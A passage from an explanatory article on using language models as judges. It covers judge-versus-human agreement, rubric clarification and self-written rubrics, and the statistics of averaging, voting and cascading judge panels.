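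On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern with each other but not with people.

The students' ratings may be too noisy to support that conclusion. An alpha of 0.09 for single students implies a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three. A judge that assessed exactly the same quality as the students, with independent errors, would then correlate with their average at about

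√(0.41 × 0.23) ≈ 0.31

The three judges averaged 0.24, which isn't far below. The students' ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, so they weren't simply careless. But they gave nearly everything high marks, which leaves little variation for any judge to match. The study covers only 22 cases. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no better than the students did.

### Clearer rubrics and greater consensus

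If judges disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, clarifying it should make them agree more. Whether they also agree more with people depends on which meaning the new wording conveys. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into smaller criteria and rewrote those on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way. The table shows the results for news summaries. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the judges' average scores and the experts' scores rank the summaries.

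| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested criteria clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Clarifying the contested criteria made the judges agree more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. Given the margin of error, tau could have changed by anywhere from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small benefit is still possible. On two other collections, of medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

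Their explanation is that the rewriting model could not know which meaning the human graders had in mind, so it could resolve a disagreement among the judges by choosing the wrong meaning. Disagreement among judges can therefore show where a rubric is ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity requires the original instructions to the graders or a small set of human scores.

Adding knowledge to the rubric can make judges disagree more. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models grade answers to writing tasks. Before scoring, each judge wrote down what it knew about the subject, listed biases it might fall into, and made its own rubric for the task. Agreement fell overall, and for DeepSeek-R1's answers the average correlation between two judges dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, which have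 established standards, and fell slightly in literature.

All these figures measure agreement among the three AI judges. The study had no human scores, so the gains in education and academic writing don't show that the judges scored more like experts. The gains are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall, because the results for finance and politics were between those for academic writing and literature.

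Song and colleagues believe the judges had agreed mainly because they all rewarded formatting, fluency and confident tone. In one supporting example, a pitch for a tutoring company in China ignored a 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. With the ordinary rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. After the judges had written down what they knew about the subject, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges disagreed more because some had noticed a serious problem.

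But judges with different rubrics may also disagree because they are scoring different things. In a further test, judges that wrote their rubrics independently had average correlations of 0.22 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and 0.25 on another model's. When all the judges had to use the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. A shared outline can therefore produce a lot of agreement without making any judge more accurate, so lower agreement without one doesn't necessarily mean the judges are more thoughtful.

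### What a panel of weak judges can correct

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ between them. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average over n judges has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 60%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%.

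In the earlier invented example, where every answer is equally polished, the weak judge had a d′ of 1.00. Averaging five such judges would raise this to 2.24 if their checks of the substance were independent, a large improvement in telling sound answers from flawed ones. If the errors in their checks had a correlation of 0.5, d′ would rise only to 1.29. In either case, polish would still add 0.89 points to every estimate, because averaging can't remove an error that all the judges make in the same direction. Experts would have to find that error and adjust the pass mark.

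A majority vote can even pass more flawed proofs than a single lenient judge would. Suppose three judges each pass 75% of flawed proofs, about as many as the most lenient judge did in the study of university mathematics. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three will pass a flawed proof 84% of the time. Requiring all three to approve would reduce this to 42%, though it would also reject more sound proofs. But if the judges all miss the same flaws, requiring all three to approve would still pass 75% of flawed proofs.

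Real panels have improved accuracy little. The judges' median verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any condition that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. They also calculated the results of a cascade, in which a cheap judge keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to another judge. With Jev first and an inexpensive language model second, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the most favourable confidence threshold. With a more expensive model second, it never beat the best single judge of either price tier by more than 1.7 points. The cascades were more useful for saving money. On most panels, they could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

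A panel can still reduce the effects of random variation between runs and of one model's preference for answers from its own family. Experts can also use the panel's disagreements to find doubtful answers. However, the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, giving the same wrong verdict on 80% to 93% of those errors, depending on the panel. Experts who check only disputed answers will miss most of these errors, so they also need to check a random sample of the answers all the judges agreed on.
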